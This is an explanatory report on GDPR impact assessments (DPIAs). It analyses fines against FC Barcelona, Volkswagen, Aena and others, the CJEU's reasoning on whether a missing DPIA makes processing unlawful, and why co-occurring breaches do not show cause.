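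International Card Services, a Dutch credit-card company with about 1.5 million customers in the Netherlands, asked customers to photograph themselves so that it could compare the picture with their identity document. The Dutch regulator fined it solely for starting these checks without a DPIA.

In October 2023 the ICO said in a preliminary notice that Snap might not have properly assessed the risks of My AI, particularly to users aged 13 to 17. Snap rewrote its DPIA during the investigation, and the ICO closed the case without a penalty in May 2024 after it was satisfied with the new version. A database of fines would therefore not contain this case, although the ICO spent months on the DPIA.

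### FC Barcelona's low scores

On 21 March 2023 the football club FC Barcelona asked its roughly 143,000 members to update their details online. Members scanned an identity document, took a selfie while moving their head to follow arrows, and could record their voice for five seconds, according to PPC Land's *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment*. Software from the Spanish company Veridas turned the selfie and the photo on the document into biometric vectors, strings of numbers that represent a face, and compared them. About 100,000 members completed the process online, and 72,187 agreed to a voice profile.

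The first complaint came a month after the launch. A member had expected to take an ordinary selfie and objected that the club had not asked for explicit consent to biometric checks. Two other people complained, and the club suspended the checks.

FC Barcelona told the Spanish regulator, the AEPD, that it had analysed the risks in advance. It had consulted the lists of processing that requires a DPIA, considered whether it was systematically monitoring people on a large scale, and completed a questionnaire about the technology, the data transfers and the suppliers. It rated 14 of 17 risks as low and the other three as negligible.

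The AEPD accepted that the document existed but not that it was a DPIA. It found faults in three of the elements that Article 35(7) requires:

- In the description, the club listed names, identity numbers and "image (photograph)", but not the biometric data it derived from the photographs.
- In the proportionality analysis, it took the facial comparison for granted and did not properly consider less intrusive methods.
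- In the risk assessment, it did not deal with the particular dangers of biometric data, and its ratings seemed too low for data this sensitive.

The omission from the description probably made the other two faults more likely. A reader who sees only "photograph" may think of a membership card photo, which is fairly low risk. The diary company would make the same mistake if it described its chats as "text messages" without mentioning health.

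Some of the low scores may have been defensible. The club's processor encrypted the vectors and deleted them after seven days, and Veridas kept no biometric data on its own servers. But the club had to explain why these safeguards were enough and compare the facial check with alternatives, such as updating details at the club's offices, as more than 10,000 members did. The club might have been able to justify a remote check for some people, such as members living abroad, but it never made the comparison.

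The club's main legal defence was that the AEPD had changed its position. When the club designed the process, the regulator's guidance said that biometric data used for authentication (confirming that someone is who they claim to be) were not special category data. The AEPD dropped its charge under Article 9 but kept the one under Article 35, because processing can be high-risk whatever category the data belong to. Consent did not exempt the club either, since a controller that has obtained consent must still carry out a DPIA if a high risk is likely, as datenschutz notizen's *Spanish AEDP v FC Barcelona* explains.

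The AEPD published its decision on 4 March 2026. The €500,000 fine is 5% of the fixed maximum for a breach of Article 35.

### Volkswagen's test car

In 2019, Austrian police stopped a Volkswagen near Salzburg during a traffic check because they noticed unusual attachments, which turned out to be cameras. A contractor was driving the car to test and train a driver-assistance system meant to prevent accidents, and the cameras recorded the surrounding traffic so that engineers could analyse errors.

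The data subjects were other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, who had no contract with Volkswagen and did not know that it was recording them. The car should have carried magnetic signs with a camera symbol and the information that Article 13 requires, but the signs were missing. The regulator of the German state of Lower Saxony, where Volkswagen has its headquarters, took up the case and found three further breaches:

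- Volkswagen had no data-processing contract with the company that carried out the drives.
- It had not done a DPIA.
- Its records of processing did not explain the technical and organisational safeguards.

When the regulator announced the €1.1 million fine in July 2022, it described each breach as minor and said Volkswagen had cooperated and quickly fixed the problems. It also said it did not object to the research drives themselves. Recording traffic to make cars safer was lawful, and Volkswagen could have done the same drives with the right preparation.

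The case shows that a controller can lack a DPIA and commit several other breaches even if the processing has a legitimate purpose and a legal basis. A DPIA might have prevented the missing signs. Someone who drew the data flow would have had to write down how people outside the car would learn about the cameras, and might then have added the signs to the checklist for each drive. But it is unclear from the announcement whether the signs were already on a checklist and the driver forgot them.

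### Fines for Article 35 alone

The largest fine in the table went to Aena, which runs Spain's main airports, and was for a breach of Article 35 only. Aena let passengers who signed up use facial recognition instead of showing their documents at security checks, bag drops and boarding gates. Spain's official gazette, BOE (2026), lists a single infringement for the company. The same list separates another company's fines by article, with €100,000 for Article 6 and €1 million for Article 25, so the AEPD would presumably have listed any other breaches it had punished Aena for.

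The fine exceeds €10 million, which is possible only because the ceiling for a company of Aena's size depends on its turnover. The AEPD also suspended the processing. According to The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025), Aena cannot restart it until the company completes a lawful DPIA. The suspension may be more useful than the fine, since it gives Aena a reason to write a better DPIA instead of just paying.

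Aena disagrees with nearly all of this. In a press statement, Aena (2025) called the DPIA a "formal obligation" and said it had completed its assessments before each programme began. It also said that passengers had given informed consent and that no data had leaked. It called the fine disproportionate and said it would go to court.

The absence of a leak is a weak argument, because Article 35 requires an assessment before anything goes wrong, and a controller can breach it without a leak. Aena's disagreement about the quality of its assessments is more substantial, because it did produce them and reasonable people can differ about how much detail is enough. However, Aena had some warning, since The Spanish Eye also reports that it had consulted the regulator twice without correcting the faults and that the project stopped in June 2024.

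The gazette cites only Article 35, but according to TodoAlicante (2025), the AEPD also found that Aena had not justified the need for the system. Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program* mentions privacy and security risks, and Aena stored the biometric data centrally. The system also kept more information than staff see when they check a passport by hand. A regulator could treat such problems as separate breaches of the principles in Article 5, or as reasons why the DPIA is inadequate, because the controller should have dealt with them there. The number of articles cited in a decision therefore depends partly on how the regulator chooses to bring the case.

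Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right, because they cannot compare the regulator's published criticism with Aena's DPIA. In November 2025 someone requested the complete case file. The AEPD refused in its *Resolución sobre solicitud de acceso a la información pública*, because the documents describe the system's architecture, security measures and exploitable weaknesses, and referred the person to the published decision.

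LaLiga, the Spanish football league, is in a similar dispute. It introduced biometric checks at the entrances to some fan stands in the 2015/16 season, as part of a wider effort by the Spanish authorities against violence and racism in sport. Enforcement Tracker's *LIGA NACIONAL DE FÚTBOL PROFESIONAL*, an entry in a database of GDPR fines, records a €1 million fine of 20 December 2024 under Article 35 alone. According to Biometric Update's *LaLiga disputes €1M fine from AEPD over stadium biometrics*, the AEPD fined the league because it had not done a DPIA. The checks began more than two years before the GDPR applied, so the duty to do a DPIA may also apply to systems older than the regulation.

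The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, received a much smaller fine. It organises the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, where it used an automated system called BREEZZ to verify visitors' identities. TechPlugged's *GSMA fined for failing to carry out DPIA on biometric data collection* reports that the AEPD fined the association €200,000 for an assessment the regulator considered superficial. The GSMA asked the AEPD to reconsider, but the AEPD upheld the fine, noting that the GDPR applied because the association has a Spanish subsidiary for managing the event.

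Nearly all these fines for breaching Article 35 alone come from Spain and concern biometric data. Such cases are straightforward for a regulator because a large biometric checking system clearly needs a DPIA. They are weak evidence of how a regulator would treat a small company whose chatbot handles health data.

### Counting the fines

No published count appears to separate fines for missing, late and inadequate DPIAs, or to show how often Article 35 is the only breach. The best starting point for such a count is Enforcement Tracker, the law firm CMS's database of GDPR fines. It listed 3,059 fines when LaLiga's ranked as the 174th largest.

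Enforcement Tracker lists the articles that each decision cites, but its violation categories are misleading for finding DPIA cases. Its entry *Aena, S.M.E., S.A* classifies Aena's fine as non-compliance with general data-processing principles, and the database classifies LaLiga's as insufficient security measures, although both fines cite only Article 35. A researcher who counted fines by category would therefore miss two of the clearest DPIA cases in Europe and might count LaLiga's as a security failure.

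Searching by article is better but still leaves gaps. The Hungarian regulator criticised Budapest Bank's assessment at length, but the breaches it listed were mainly of other articles. Such a search would also miss unpublished decisions, and it would miss Snap because the ICO imposed no fine. Somebody would still have to read each decision to tell whether a company had written an inadequate assessment or none at all.

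Spain accounts for 1,078 of the 3,059 fines, or 35%. Its regulator, the AEPD, issues and publishes many fines, so this share does not mean that Spanish companies break the law more often. An international count of Article 35 cases would largely reflect the AEPD's policy. A country with no Article 35 fines may have excellent DPIAs or a regulator that prefers reprimands.

Comparing Article 35 with other provisions by the value of fines would be even worse, because the result would mostly reflect the Aena decision, which a court could still overturn. BDO's *La AEPD en 2025*, a consultancy's review, lists 325 Spanish fines for 2025, totalling €48.1 million. Aena's fine makes up 21% of that sum. The total rose by 35% from 2024, but without Aena's fine it would have risen by only about 7%.

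The most useful count would therefore start with all published decisions that mention a DPIA, whether or not they cite Article 35. Two people would read each decision and record whether the DPIA was missing, late or inadequate, and which other breaches the regulator found. This would be a lot of work because the decisions are in more than 20 languages, though language models could now do much of the first reading.

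### Whether a missing DPIA makes the processing unlawful

If a missing DPIA made the processing itself unlawful, the consequences would be much greater than a fine. Article 17(1)(d) of the GDPR gives people the right to have unlawfully processed data erased, and Article 18(1)(b) lets them have the processing restricted instead. All 40,000 users of the mood diary could then require the company to delete their chats just because it did its DPIA late.

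The Court of Justice considered a similar argument about two other duties. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 4 May 2023, C-60/22, Bundesrepublik Deutschland (BAMF)* describes an asylum seeker's challenge to a decision of Germany's migration office. The office had kept an electronic file on the person and sent extracts to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, but it could not produce the complete record of processing that Article 30 requires or an arrangement between joint controllers under Article 26. The Wiesbaden court asked whether these failures made the processing unlawful, and whether the person could therefore demand erasure or restriction.

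The CJEU (2023) answered no. HÄRTING's *Good things come in threes* summarises the reasoning with references to the judgment:

1. Processing must comply with the principles in Article 5(1) and meet one of the conditions for lawfulness in Article 6 (paragraph 57).
2. A breach of Article 26 or 30 is not in itself "unlawful processing" for the purposes of erasure or restriction (paragraphs 61 and 66).
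3. Such a breach does not automatically mean that the controller has violated the accountability principle in Article 5(2), read together with the principles in Article 5(1).

The Court also relied on the structure of the GDPR. The principles and legal bases are in Chapter II, while Articles 26 and 30 are among the controller's obligations in Chapter IV, and the two groups have different maximum fines. A controller that neglects its records has still broken the law, but the remedy is, for example, an order from a regulator rather than automatic erasure.

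The judgment does not mention impact assessments, and the Court does not appear to have extended it to Article 35 since. The Court came closest to the subject in *Landeshauptstadt Wiesbaden* (2024), a case about compulsory fingerprints in identity cards. It held that the EU legislature did not have to do a DPIA before adopting the rules, because passing a law is not processing personal data. It did not decide what follows when a controller is required to do a DPIA and has not done one.

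Most of the Court's reasoning fits Article 35 well. Article 35 is also in Chapter IV, Article 6 does not list a DPIA among its conditions, and the lower maximum fine applies. If a clinic has a valid legal basis, collects only what it needs and protects its records, it would be odd if every patient could demand erasure because the DPIA was missing, especially since erasure could be dangerous for some of them.

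There are also arguments against extending the ruling. A controller can reconstruct a record of processing afterwards, but the GDPR requires a DPIA before the processing starts so that the result can change the plan. A DPIA is also more substantive than a record, because the controller must test whether it needs the data at all. A court might therefore treat a DPIA as a condition for starting high-risk processing.

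The first view seems more convincing. If the processing would have failed a necessity test, it probably already breaches the principles in Article 5, and a court can rule it unlawful for that reason without treating the missing DPIA as a separate ground. If it would have passed, erasing the data would punish the controller without protecting anyone from unnecessary processing.

In the diary's case, users probably could not demand erasure merely because the DPIA was late. They have two simpler routes than arguing about C-60/22. They could demand erasure of chats more than 90 days old under Article 17(1)(a), which covers data the organisation no longer needs, and they could also withdraw their consent to the use of their health data.

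Under Article 58(2), a regulator can, without waiting for a court ruling, order a controller to comply or temporarily ban the processing, as the AEPD did with Aena's facial recognition. If a company's product depends on the data, a ban until the DPIA is ready may affect it almost as much as a ruling that the processing is unlawful, except that the company can keep the data it already has.

Users might also claim compensation under Article 82, but a missing DPIA would not be enough by itself. The Court held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a claimant must prove an infringement, damage, and a causal link between them. A diary user whose chats had reached the analytics firm would therefore do better to base the claim on the unlawful disclosure than on the failure to carry out a DPIA that might have prevented it.

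### Why breaches that occur together do not show cause

Regulators usually ask for a DPIA after they suspect a problem. FC Barcelona's case began with a complaint about consent, Volkswagen's with a traffic check, and Aena's with a complaint from Fundación Éticas. Companies that attract no attention are much less likely to be asked for a DPIA, so few of the ones that lack it appear in the decisions.

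This selection can create an impressive pattern out of nothing. Imagine 1,000 companies whose processing requires a DPIA. Of these, 400 have not done one, and 30% of the companies in each group have committed some other breach:

| | No DPIA | DPIA done |
|---|---|---|
| Another breach | 120 | 180 |
| No other breach | 280 | 420 |

In this example, having a DPIA does not affect whether a company commits other breaches. Now suppose the regulator investigates only the 300 companies with another breach, because people complain about those. It finds 120 missing DPIAs, all at companies that broke another rule. Only 30% of companies without a DPIA committed another breach, but a reader of the regulator's decisions might conclude that all of them did, because the decisions leave out the 280 that otherwise complied.

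In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened one of two Irish inquiries into X's AI model Grok, this one about the use of Europeans' public posts to train the model. In its announcement, the Commission referred to "a range of key provisions", in particular on lawfulness and transparency, but did not name Article 35.

The other inquiry does cover Article 35. On 16 February 2026 the Data Protection Commission notified X of an investigation into sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had apparently created with Grok and published without consent. The Commission is examining whether X complied with the principles in Article 5, had a legal basis under Article 6, met the requirement for data protection by design in Article 25 and carried out a DPIA where one was required. It raised the question of a DPIA after the images had appeared, and opening an inquiry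 does not establish that X breached any of these articles.

Even without this selection, missing DPIAs and other breaches could have a common cause. A company with no DPO, a tight deadline and managers who do not care about privacy may well skip the assessment and also write a poor privacy notice. If it then bought a DPIA from a consultant and changed nothing else, its notice would still be poor. For the same reason, Iwaya and colleagues could not show that a PIA prevents faults in mental health apps.

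A finding of another violation can also lead a court to find a DPIA deficient. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled on live facial recognition by South Wales Police. The force had written a DPIA, and a lower court had accepted it. The Court of Appeal found that the rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where, which violated the right to private life. It then held that the DPIA was deficient because the police had written it on the assumption that there was no such violation. The case arose under the British rules for law enforcement, but a regulator could reason the same way under the GDPR. If it decides that a company had no legal basis, it can then fault the DPIA for having claimed one.

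Budapest Bank broke the law even though its own assessment had recognised that the processing was high-risk. The bank used AI to analyse recordings of calls for signs of emotion, so that it could decide which unhappy customers to phone back. It did not properly tell callers about the analysis or give them an effective way to object. A better description of the risk would probably have changed little, because the bank did not act on the risk it had already identified.

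Some decisions offer modest support for a causal link between weak assessments and problems in practice. Mercadona's DPIA ignored its employees, so the company had no analysis of whether the cameras were acceptable for people who, unlike customers, could not avoid them by going to another supermarket. FC Barcelona did not properly consider alternatives and went ahead with a method that drew complaints within a month. In both cases, the gap in the assessment concerns the same subject as the problem in practice, which is better evidence of a causal link than two unrelated breaches in one decision.

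The law firm ECIJA describes another example, an April 2024 decision in which the AEPD found an employer's DPIA for its use of workers' fingerprints insufficient. The employer stored a code derived from each fingerprint separately from the worker's identity, but the regulator found no measures that kept access to the two separate. The employer also could not prove that it deleted the original fingerprint after capture. A good DPIA should include evidence of both safeguards, and gathering that evidence would have shown the employer whether they were in place.

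But this is an argument about what would probably have happened. The employer could have found the gap and left it open, as Budapest Bank did. To measure the effect, a regulator would have to choose high-risk products at random, before anyone complained, and check both the DPIA and the product. It could also choose half of a group of companies at random, help them complete their DPIAs, and test the products of both halves a year later. No regulator appears to have tried either method.
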